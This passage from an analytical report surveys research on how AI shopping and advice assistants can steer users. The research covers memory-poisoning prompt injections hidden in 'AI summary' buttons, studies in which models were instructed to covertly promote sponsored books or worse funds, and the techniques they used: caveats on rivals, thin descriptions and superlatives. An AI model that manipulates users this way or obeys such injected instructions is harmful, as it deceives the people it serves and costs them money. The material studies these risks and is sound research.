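Outsiders also try to give a source more weight by planting a recommendation in the assistant's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding requests behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Anyone who clicked one also unknowingly asked their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies, all real businesses, in fields including health and finance. These were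 attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft says several previously reported techniques no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

The planted request and the February Grok instruction both concern which sources to believe, but they differ in reach and in what users can do about them. A company has to get each person to click, and if this works, it leaves an entry in that person's memory settings. Most assistants let users read and delete such entries, according to Microsoft, but few people would think to look. The Grok instruction took effect without a click, and although users could read it, only xAI could remove it.

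### Putting a summary first

A shop can place its own AI summary of customer reviews above the reviews themselves, as Amazon does. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this order in *First Impressions*. They asked 278 people in the United States to judge four products as purchases for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read each product's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, all participants rated their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

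The researchers also varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative. They reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries, so a camera with "fast" autofocus in one version had "slow" autofocus in the other. They measured a source's influence as the change in a person's rating immediately after the person read it, counting movement toward the source's verdict as positive.

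On average, a summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intent by 0.61 points. This is largely persuasion, because a summary gives reasons to like or dislike a product. Comparing people who saw the summary first with people who saw the reviews first comes closer to measuring the effect of order alone, since everyone eventually saw both. When the summary came first, attitudes moved 0.250 points further toward what people read, and purchase intent moved 0.221 points further.

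Those two coefficients are averages over summaries and reviews, and a follow-up analysis traced the effect mainly to the summaries. Reviews influenced people about equally in either position, but summaries influenced attitude by about half a point more when they came first. Wang and colleagues explain this as anchoring, in which a first impression limits how much later judgements change. The effect may also have a simpler cause, since a summary adds little for someone who has just read four reviews saying the same thing.

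When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews influenced people more, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Disagreement increased people's movement toward the reviews by 0.67 points on the attitude scale, but toward the summary by less than 0.1. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." A shopper can therefore undo much of a slanted summary's effect by reading the reviews, provided the operator hasn't selected those as well. Everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, however, and a shopper in a hurry may stop at the summary.

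Participants also seemed to underestimate how much the AI summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27–28%. This comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and someone might be swayed by a summary yet find the reviews more helpful because they confirmed it. Participants did have some sense of what had moved them, since their ranking matched the more influential source about two-thirds of the time.

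Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. A shop may therefore increase sales more by softening the complaints in its summary than by adding praise. The size of these effects in a real shop is uncertain, because nobody spent money and the reversed summaries were blunter than Amazon's usual ones.

### Citing a source without its commercial ties

The magazine that prefers Model A may earn a commission when its readers buy one. If the assistant repeats the magazine's verdict and links to the review, the link looks the same as one to an independent test. Wen and colleagues call this undisclosed commercial influence.

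An assistant's operator may have commercial deals that lead the assistant to feature some sources over others, which *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls "paid visibility". The paper adds that such deals aren't inherently harmful, and that access to licensed publications could make an assistant's research more credible.

A shopper can open the cited review and look for a notice about commissions. Wen and colleagues propose that assistants do this check for the shopper and add a label when a cited page contains clear signs of a commercial tie, such as links that track sales. This would flag many magazines that earn commission from headphone sales, but it could easily miss a private contract between the magazine and the operator, which may leave no trace on the page.

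A citation may reassure people even if it doesn't support the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI answers to nine questions on public issues such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted the answers more when they included reference links, and invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. A smaller study by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though sceptical people may be more likely to check.

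These experiments measured trust, but they did not test persuasion toward a product or record what anyone chose. They still suggest that an operator could make a one-sided answer more believable by adding links, since few readers will check the links against the text.

Labelling an answer as AI output appears to add less credibility than including links does. Li and Aral also showed people identical information labelled either as AI output or as ordinary search results, and people trusted the AI version slightly less on average, though this result was less robust than their other findings. People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time evaluating them, so the users who rely on assistants most may be the least likely to notice a slanted answer.

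### What an expert's endorsement is worth to an AI shopper

Claims of authority influence assistants as well as people. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, expressed the strength of such claims as a price. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps and recorded how often the model still recommended it. The *price-equivalent* (PE) is the smallest premium at which the model recommends the product no more than half the time:

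$$PE = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

Here *g* is the premium as a percentage of the original price, and *S(g)* is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the added sentence. The price-equivalent of "Recommended by audio experts" was 19.8% on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the sentence offset a price increase of almost $26 on a $130 pair of headphones.

When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the added claim at least 95% of the time for each of six claims, but the claims' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Measuring only how often it chose the product at equal prices would hide these differences.

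Endorsements had much less influence when the expert's field didn't match the product. When Buecheler and colleagues attributed the endorsement of a coffee machine to the audio experts, its price-equivalent fell to 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for an endorsement from a relevant kind of expert. GPT-4o had no way to check whether any expert had recommended either product. It is reasonable to give a genuine endorsement some weight, so the measured influence doesn't by itself show that the model made a mistake.

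The premium varied widely between models, and the same sentence was worth only 1.6% on Claude Sonnet. At equal prices, every model in the comparison, including Claude, chose the endorsed headphones in at least 75% of trials, but Claude switched to the other pair as soon as the endorsed pair cost more. The percentages are rough, because the study used only six pairs of products in each category and rewording the task moved the larger premiums by up to eight points.

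The added sentence is persuasion, but its audience is the model. The shopper may see only a recommendation for Model A and never learn that an unnamed expert tipped the balance, so for the shopper the effect is a silent change in what the assistant selects. Sellers write such sentences, but an operator could remove unverified endorsements from every listing, or only from the listings of products that earn it nothing. (The same audit tested other wordings and list position, which the next two sections take up.)

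### When ranking by reliability becomes steering

Ranking sources is part of an assistant's job. An assistant helping a shopper should give a laboratory's measurements more weight than an anonymous sales page. Models already have some sensible preferences. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers concerned health, but only 19% when they concerned computer vision. The researchers take no position on whether such preferences are good in general, but note that these preferences may help people find high-quality work.

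Ranking and steering differ in the reason for the order. A ranking by reliability depends on how accurate each source has been on the kind of question the user is asking, so it would stay the same if the operator's commission moved from Model A to Model B. If the laboratory rose in the ranking as soon as Model B paid a higher commission, the operator was steering. An operator can test its own system this way, but outsiders usually have to judge by the ranking rule, if they can find it.

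The wording of the February Grok instruction is enough to show that it was unjustified. It excluded sources for what they said about two men, one of whom owned the company, without mentioning their accuracy. A developer can sometimes justify filtering sources by their conclusions. For example, a medical assistant may reasonably ignore websites that promote a discredited cancer cure, because independent evidence has settled that question. But xAI offered no evidence that the sources it excluded were mistaken. The July instruction is harder to judge, because some media reports are biased and a developer could sincerely want its model to allow for that. To tell whether this was a judgement of reliability, an outsider would need to know which outlets Grok discounted and whether it treated reports favourable to Musk the same way.

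An operator can also have mixed motives. It might license the magazine because its reviews are good, and then have a financial reason to feature them. The operator is steering users if it ranks the magazine's opinion on noise reduction above the laboratory's measurements because it paid for the magazine, but the licence alone isn't steering.

A source ranking can harm users even when no operator intends it to. The models that Song and colleagues tested passed over better products because of the retailer's name, though no operator had asked them to. The operator's response to such an error matters. If an operator finds that its assistant overrates a retailer that pays the operator commission, and leaves the error in place because sales are good, users get the same bad advice as if the operator had written the bias into the system prompt.

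## How the options are described

After an assistant has chosen its sources and shortlist, it still has to describe each product in a few lines. Its descriptions can favour Model A even if every statement is true and Model B stays on the list. Part of this is persuasion, and the rest comes from how much the assistant writes about each product and what it leaves out.

### How true sentences can mislead

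Suppose Model A runs for 50 hours on a charge and Model B for 30. Model A reduces train noise by 20 decibels and Model B by 30, so the train sounds roughly twice as loud through Model A. The shopper travels for an hour a day, five days a week.

An assistant frames by *emphasis* when it gives a fact more prominence than it deserves. "Model A lasts two-thirds longer" is true, but this shopper would charge Model A every ten weeks and Model B every six, a difference that hardly matters. If the answer opens with battery life and contains no other figure, the shopper may think battery life is the main difference.

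The assistant can also give *uneven detail*. It could write four sentences about Model A, covering its comfort, its carrying case and how well it suits a commute, and then describe Model B as "over-ear headphones with noise cancelling". Model B may be just as comfortable and come with a case, but the shopper can't tell whether it lacks these features or the assistant didn't mention them.

An assistant can exploit the same uncertainty by attaching caveats to only one option, since a shopper who reads a warning about Model B can't tell whether Model A has the same fault.

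Omission can even look fair. The assistant could compare the two models only on battery life, comfort and price, and leave out noise reduction. This would treat them alike but omit Model B's main advantage.

A fact-checker would find no errors in any line of such an answer, because the fault is in the comparison. Finding it requires comparing the two descriptions to see whether the assistant applied the same standard to both. The descriptions don't have to be equally long. If Model B has a known fault, an honest adviser mentions it, and a shopper who asks for quiet should hear more about noise. But the reason for any difference in treatment should come from the products or the request, not from a commission.

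An operator can have the model write slanted descriptions for it. In its product data, the operator can put a hidden mark on each *sponsored option*, meaning one that earns the operator money or another benefit when a user selects it. The operator can then use the system prompt to tell the model to make the marked products sound more attractive, without specifying how.

### An experiment with sponsored books

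Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested instructions of this kind on 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the study. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s and cost $7.40 on average.

The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Nobody had paid for the promotion, and the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

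Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement** was an ordinary search page with ten books on it, and the two sponsored books came first.
- **Chat placement** replaced the search page with an AI assistant. It answered a request with five books in a row that the participant could swipe through, starting with the sponsored one. Every book had its normal catalogue description.
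- **Persuasion** used the same row of books, but the model wrote the descriptions. It had instructions to push people strongly toward the sponsored book and not to reveal the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion** kept the push, but a "Sponsored" label appeared on the book and the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products.
- **Concealed persuasion** hid the sponsorship too, and the model had instructions to push so subtly that nobody would notice.

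The researchers randomly assigned each person who used a chat version to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The table gives the main results, and the text below explains the last four columns.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
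| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

People chose a sponsored book almost three times as often with persuasion as with search placement. The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Concealment lowered the rate by 20.5 points to 40.7%, which is still about twice what it would be if people chose at random.

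The result doesn't depend on one model. Under plain persuasion, the rate ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, the differences between models weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Position or description

Chat placement is a case of silent arrangement, since the sponsored book came first and nobody argued for it. People chose that book 26.8% of the time, which is reliably above the 20% expected from blind choice, so putting it first in the chat had some effect, though a small one. The rate was 4.4 points higher than with search placement, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

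Moving from chat placement to persuasion added 34.4 points (interval 25.4 to 43.3). Participants in both versions saw the same kind of row, generally with the sponsored book first, and the main difference was what the model wrote. The 61.2% therefore reflects position and description together, while the 34.4 points approximate the effect of description alone. They would overstate that effect if first place matters more when the first book also gets the most praise.

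Salvi and colleagues changed who wrote the descriptions as well as their slant, since chat placement used catalogue text. This probably matters little. A model may write livelier descriptions than a publisher, but the software picked the sponsored book at random, so without an instruction to favour it, the model's description of that book should be no livelier on average than its descriptions of the others.

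The experiment doesn't show that order is unimportant in general. Participants could see all five books with a few swipes, and many readers have firm tastes. Order may matter more to a shopper who reads about only the first of thirty unfamiliar products.

### What the models wrote

To find out how the models had done it, Salvi and colleagues read a sample of conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three AI models then checked every description in the three persuasion versions for these techniques. A technique counted as present only if all three models agreed.

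Under plain persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language in descriptions of sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than in descriptions of their rivals. They also more often tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and made claims about its reception that the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute (by 43 points). They seldom gave demonstrably false praise, which was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

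Rival books got caveats or discouraging remarks 55 percentage points more often than sponsored books, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer.

Salvi and colleagues then asked which techniques went with success. In simplified form, they estimated

$$P(\text{sponsored choice}) = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{11} \beta_k \Delta_k + \text{adjustments for version and model}$$

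Δ*ₖ* measures how one-sidedly the model used technique *k* to favour sponsored books in a conversation. It is 0 if the model treated all the books alike. For caveats, it is 1 if the model gave one for every rival book and for no sponsored book. The coefficient *βₖ* is the difference in the chance that the user chose a sponsored book when Δ*ₖ* is 1 rather than 0.

Caveats about rivals had the largest reliable coefficient, at 20.9 points, followed by thin descriptions of rivals at 18.9 and appeals to the reader's own tastes at 11.8. None of the other eight techniques had a clear association with the choice.

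The data can't establish whether running down the competing books works better than praising the sponsored one, because nearly every sponsored book got superlatives, leaving hardly any conversations without them to compare. The estimates are also somewhat fragile. When the researchers added measures of length and confident tone, the coefficients for caveats, thin descriptions and personal appeals shrank to between 10 and 17 points, and none was still significant after correction. This is partly because the measures overlap, since a thin description is also a short one.

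The bigger problem is that the analysis is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions, but not to techniques, which the models chose in each conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a short, funny novel, and the sponsored book is the only one of the five that fits. A model would have good reason to add caveats to the other four, and the reader would probably choose the sponsored book anyway. Caveats and sponsored choices would then be correlated even if the caveats had no effect.

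The concealed version, in which the models were instructed to write descriptions of similar length, offers some further evidence that thin descriptions matter. The gap in thin descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, the sponsored book's advantage in length fell from 67 words to 29, and fewer people chose sponsored books. But the models also toned down their caveats and made about half as many personal appeals, so it is unclear how much of the drop in sponsored choices came from fuller descriptions of the rivals. The eleven techniques together account for a little over half of the drop.

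A cleaner experiment would keep the sponsored book's description the same and vary only the rivals' descriptions, showing one group the full versions and another group one-line versions. Any difference in sales would then be the effect of shortening the rivals' descriptions.

### Whether neglect is persuasion

Salvi and colleagues describe their result as partly "selective neglect", and write that sponsored products "did not need to be oversold when everything else was quietly undersold". They call everything the instructed models did "persuasion", but only some of what the models did fits that word if it means giving reasons or appeals.

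A caveat such as "Some readers found the pacing slow" gives the user a reason not to buy a rival book, and so indirectly a reason to buy the sponsored one. The user can consider the remark, look for reviews that disagree, or decide that slow pacing is fine.

A thin description gives the reader nothing to consider. One example from the research, "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", is accurate and contains no criticism, and some readers want exactly that. The description puts the book at a disadvantage only because the book next to it has an enthusiastic paragraph. A thin description is part of the choice architecture, like a small photograph or a place at the bottom of the page.

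Readers may take a short, flat description as a sign that the assistant thinks little of the book, just as an employer may suspect a poor opinion behind a job reference that confirms only the dates of employment. If so, the description does give them a reason to pass over the book, but a bad one, because the line is short due to the sponsorship, not the book. That would bring the technique closer to deception. Readers may also draw no conclusion and simply find the longer description more interesting. They weren't asked about this in the study.

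The 61.2% therefore combines the effects of open praise, arguments against rivals, and unstated differences in the effort put into describing each option, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Thin descriptions are hard even for trained readers to judge, and the two researchers who coded a test sample by hand agreed less about them than about any other technique.

### What people noticed and what they kept

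After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, toward which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and is zero for anyone who reported no bias.

Most people reported no bias. Under plain persuasion, 22.3% noticed bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With search placement and chat placement, around 11% reported bias, but they were much worse at identifying which books had benefited, so some people evidently suspect bias whatever they see.

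That background rate makes the concealed version more striking. The 14.6% who reported bias there are statistically indistinguishable from the 11% who did so when no model was pushing anything. Those who did notice were still right about 68% of the books they named, so the slant was visible to someone looking for it. (Why labels help so little is a question for a later section.)

Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book, to test whether people valued their choice. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions. The researchers had expected the chat versions to do better. They take the result as a sign that the models had really convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily taken the money.

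This is plausible, but the test is crude. Most participants in every version gave up a book for a dollar, so few can have wanted it much. The intervals are also too wide to rule out differences of several points in either direction. Someone still swayed by a glowing description may keep a book for that reason, so the test measures how much people wanted the book at that moment, not how well it suited them. Letting participants read the books might have settled the matter, but after collecting the data the researchers found they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead.

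The researchers then explained the purpose of the study, told people which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept their book hardly changed with search placement, but fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each persuasion version.

The five-point change is small partly because only people who had kept their book could give it up. Under plain persuasion, about 152 people had kept theirs, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, changed their minds and took the dollar. Five others switched the opposite way. With search placement, 10 of about 133 gave up their book.

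These figures help test the fourth premise of the argument about manipulation, that users would object if they learned how the operator made the selection. Some users clearly did object, and the test probably missed others, because a person can resent the steering and still prefer a novel to a dollar, and nobody could swap for a different book. But the debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have caused some of the objection. The drop with chat placement also suggests that people dislike learning that an assistant promoted something, even when the promotion barely worked.

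### Measuring the loss

Salvi and colleagues can't say whether the steering harmed anyone, because there is no right answer to which of five well-liked novels is best for a given reader. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by using a choice with a right answer. Participants in their online experiment chose between two funds that tracked the same invented stock index and differed only in their fees. For any given investor, one fund was a dominated option, meaning that it paid out less however the market moved.

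The investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Only then did they learn the exact fees. One fund charged 2 units on each payment and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units on each payment and took 3%. The final value of either fund is

$$R = (x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)\,G$$

where *x* is the amount paid in each period, *β* the charge on each payment, *α* the percentage taken at the end, and *G* the growth of the index, which is the same for both funds. The 9% fund therefore pays 0.91(*x* − 2)*G* and the 3% fund pays 0.97(*x* − 6)*G*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (4 − 0.06*x*)*G*, which is positive if *x* is below about 66.7 and negative above it. Small investors should choose the 9% fund and large investors the 3% fund.

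The formula also gives the cost of the wrong choice. Someone who invests all 100 units in each period ends up with 89.18*G* in the 9% fund and 91.18*G* in the 3% fund, so choosing wrongly costs 2.2% of the investment. The cost is 2.3% for someone who invests 50 units and 26% at the minimum investment of 15 units, because the 6-unit charge then takes so much of each payment.

This set-up is well suited to misleading people with true statements. The 3% fund is the worse choice for someone who invests 50 units, but a chatbot can correctly tell them that its management fee is only a third of the other fund's. For someone who invests 100 units, the 9% fund is worse, but the chatbot can correctly say that it charges 2 units per payment while the other charges 6.

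Of 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Another 600 consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instructed to steer them subtly toward one of the funds, chosen at random. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it, compared with 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Bad advice lowered the share who chose the better fund by about 29 percentage points compared with no advice.

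When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests, so the bad advice wasn't due to an inability to identify the better fund.

Chatbot promotion also worsened the choices of people who could manage well alone. Among investors for whom the 3% fund was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did after talking to a chatbot that promoted the other fund. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may have been right by luck, since simply picking the lower percentage leads to the 3% fund.

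Greubel and colleagues also compared a chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's bank with human advisers who earned a bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. When each promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors with an untrained human adviser still chose the better one, compared with 35.2% of those with the bank's chatbot. The figure was 38.4% for investors whose adviser reported working as a financial adviser, although that group was smaller. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but they followed its advice about as often as other investors followed the neutral chatbot's.

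These results measure persuasion, since the chatbot could not hide an option or a price from investors who all had the full fees of both funds. About 91% of the chatbot transcripts contained an argument about fees, and most also contained a clear recommendation. The study therefore can't show how investors would choose if the chatbot described the better fund in little detail but made no such argument.

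The study shows that steering can cost people money without their noticing much. Investors who heard the neutral chatbot make the case for the worse fund rated their satisfaction with its advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 among those who heard the case for the better fund. But the sums were tiny. On average market returns, a person who invested everything in the worse fund lost less than six pence. Someone investing real savings might check the advice more carefully, but would also have more to lose, because annual fees on a pension compound over decades.

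### Framing that nobody ordered

A model can also change the tone of what it describes without being told to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

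For the Amazon reviews, three of the models changed the label 14.5% to 16% of the time, while Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, did so 34.5% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to tone down praise. Reversals between positive and negative were much rarer.

In one example, a customer who was returning a Samsung tablet wrote a long review that praised its apps, speed, low weight and looks but complained about its storage, connection and battery. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept those complaints and the praise for the apps and customisation. It left out the speed, the weight, the looks and the remark that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. The label changed from neutral to negative, although each sentence of the summary matches something in the review.

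Alessa and colleagues defined framing narrowly, as a change in one of three labels, and any inconsistency in the labelling model would also count as a change. They didn't test whether the summaries affected anyone's decisions. The models were small or old even when the study appeared, so the rates may not hold for current assistants. Asking for an unbiased summary didn't reliably help. With one Llama model, it lowered the rate for news interviews from 21.9% to 21.0% but raised it for product reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%.

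Accidental framing of this kind makes deliberate framing harder to prove. If a summary of Model B's reviews is less favorable than the reviews themselves, a single answer can't show whether the operator asked for that or the model left out some praise by accident.

Accidental changes have no connection with commission, so over many answers they should affect sponsored and unsponsored products about equally, unless the model already prefers certain brands. To rule that out, an operator can use the same test as for source rankings and move the sponsorship from Model A to Model B. If the caveats and thin descriptions move to Model A, the sponsorship is causing them. Salvi and colleagues marked products as sponsored at random, so accident can't explain their 96-point gap in superlatives. An outsider can't move the sponsorship, so they have to collect many answers and find out which products earn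 the operator money.

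## Which options appear, in what order, and what happens by default

An operator that wants to sell more of Model A can describe every product fairly and still steer shoppers by how it arranges the options. It can leave Model B off the list, put Model A first, or place Model A in the basket so that the shopper only has to approve it. All three are forms of silent arrangement, because the operator gives the shopper no argument for Model A.

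### Leaving an option out

*Illustration 1 (invented numbers).* Three pairs of headphones fit the shopper's request. When the assistant lists all of them, 50% of shoppers buy Model B, 30% buy Model A and 20% buy Model C. The operator then removes Model B. If Model B's former buyers split between the other two in the same 30:20 ratio as everyone else, Model A's share rises to

$$\frac{30}{30+20} = 60\%$$

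The operator doubled its sales of Model A. Half of all shoppers lost their first choice, and 60% of them bought Model A instead.

The result depends heavily on where Model B's buyers go. They presumably wanted quiet, so if Model C blocks more noise than Model A, most of them may move to Model C. It also matters which rival the operator removes:

| Model | All three listed | B removed, its buyers split 30:20 | B removed, four in five of its buyers take C | C removed, its buyers split 50:30 |
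|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 40% | 37.5% |
| B | 50% | – | – | 62.5% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 60% | – |

An operator with good sales records can see which products compete for the same buyers and leave out the rival whose buyers are most likely to switch to Model A. Some shoppers would give up or look elsewhere instead, but the table doesn't count them.

An operator can also steer choices by adding an option. Suppose it lists a "Model A Lite" at the same price as Model A but with a shorter battery life. The Lite is a dominated option, so hardly anyone buys it, but Model A looks like good value next to it. Psychologists call such a product a decoy. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites research on people in which decoys shifted choices by 20–30%.

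### Ordering the list

A shopper who reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable pair will never reach Model B in third place, so listing it there has the same effect on that shopper as leaving it out. Order should have less influence on someone who reads the whole list before deciding, so its effect probably depends on how long the list is and how much the shopper cares about the choice.

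Evidence from human participants is limited. Salvi and colleagues detected no effect of placement in their book experiment, but both layouts put sponsored books first, so the result doesn't settle how much order matters. It is even less informative about omission or defaults, because the researchers didn't remove rival books or preselect a book.

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave 348 people a much longer list, a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts, and asked them to pick 10 to 15 items. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, some saw it sorted by ChatGPT, and some saw it sorted by ChatGPT using information about them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's selections were.

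But those two measures describe a person's whole selection, and an operator usually cares about one product. A sponsored film could double its audience without making anyone's list noticeably more ordinary. People with ten or more picks also have room for both their own favourites and something from the top of the page, whereas the headphone shopper buys only one pair.

Grouping may matter as well as order. *Meaningless Means #1* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2022) describes an experiment in which 750 people imagined dinner at a restaurant and chose from a menu with two vegetarian dishes and six others. People were less likely to order a vegetarian dish when the menu put them in their own section. That version also moved the vegetarian dishes to the end, so order might have caused the drop, but a later experiment that balanced the order found the same effect. An assistant could similarly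 list Model A under "Best for commuting" and Model B under "For frequent flyers", although those headings also make claims about the products and so mildly persuade.

### What happens if the user only approves

*Illustration 2 (invented numbers).* The assistant puts Model A in the basket and asks the shopper to confirm. Of all shoppers, 40% approve without examining the choice. The other 60% look at the alternatives, and 30% of them would choose Model A anyway. Model A's share is then

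$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.58$$

or 58%, compared with 30% if everybody had looked. In general, if a share *a* of shoppers approve unexamined and a share *s* of the rest would pick the product, the default adds *a*(1 − *s*) to its sales. The gain is therefore largest for products that few people want. With the same 40% approving, a product that only one shopper in ten would choose gets 46%, while one that eight in ten would choose rises only to 88%.

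Real shoppers are probably less compliant, because people notice a strange item in their basket. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a research overview, reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. An operator would do best with a default plausible enough that shoppers don't check it, and Model A fits that description well.

The operator can also combine these levers. If it removes Model B, so that 60% of those who compare choose Model A, and then makes Model A the default, Model A's share rises from 30% to 76% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60) without any change to what the assistant says about the products.

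Defaults work for at least three reasons, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that accepting the default takes less effort, as when a user can approve Model A with one tap but has to go back to the search to reject it.

People may also take a default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. This effect could be especially strong with an assistant, because the shopper has asked it for advice and a filled basket looks like the answer.

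Endowment makes the default option the reference point. A shopper with Model A already in the basket tends to see switching to Model B as giving up 20 hours of battery life to gain 10 decibels of quiet. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) explains the effect through loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If the basket had started with Model B, the same shopper would have felt the loss of quiet more strongly.

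Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where people got something unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, meaning that the two groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In yes-or-no choices, the default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. (The 28 points in Illustration 2 are close to this only by chance.)

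The results varied widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. They were more effective in consumer choices than in other areas, and when they worked through endorsement or endowment. This suggests that defaults are likely to work well in shopping assistants. But most of the choices studied concerned a single thing, such as joining a pension plan or registering as an organ donor. A basket pre-filled with one of several competing products is a different kind of default, and its effect may be larger or smaller than 27 points.

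*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (2023) reviews nine changes to the defaults in the hospital software that doctors use to order drugs and tests. All nine changed what doctors ordered. One hospital team wanted more platelet counts after blood transfusions. Doctors ordered the count for 7% of patients before the team made it the default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the team reversed the default to check that it had caused the increase, the rate fell back to 7.5%. Several of the nine changes were tested in studies at serious risk of bias, but the reversal makes it hard to attribute this result to anything but the default. The doctors were trained professionals, and the default changed a decision they made often without anyone trying to persuade them.

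### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one of many kinds of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work overall. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies. After a correction to the data, the average effect was *d* = 0.43, based on 447 measured effects. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than those that changed how the choice was described or reminded people of their intentions.

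This doesn't necessarily contradict Salvi and colleagues, who found description more powerful than placement. The nudge studies typically tested descriptions such as nutrition labels, not sales copy written to promote one product.

Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish successful experiments and leave failed ones unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined models that estimate how often unsuccessful results go missing with models that check whether less precise studies report suspiciously large effects. After this adjustment, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

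For structural nudges, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect. For nudges based on information, the same methods gave strong evidence that the average effect is zero. The title of the reply is therefore too sweeping for structural nudges, which matter most here.

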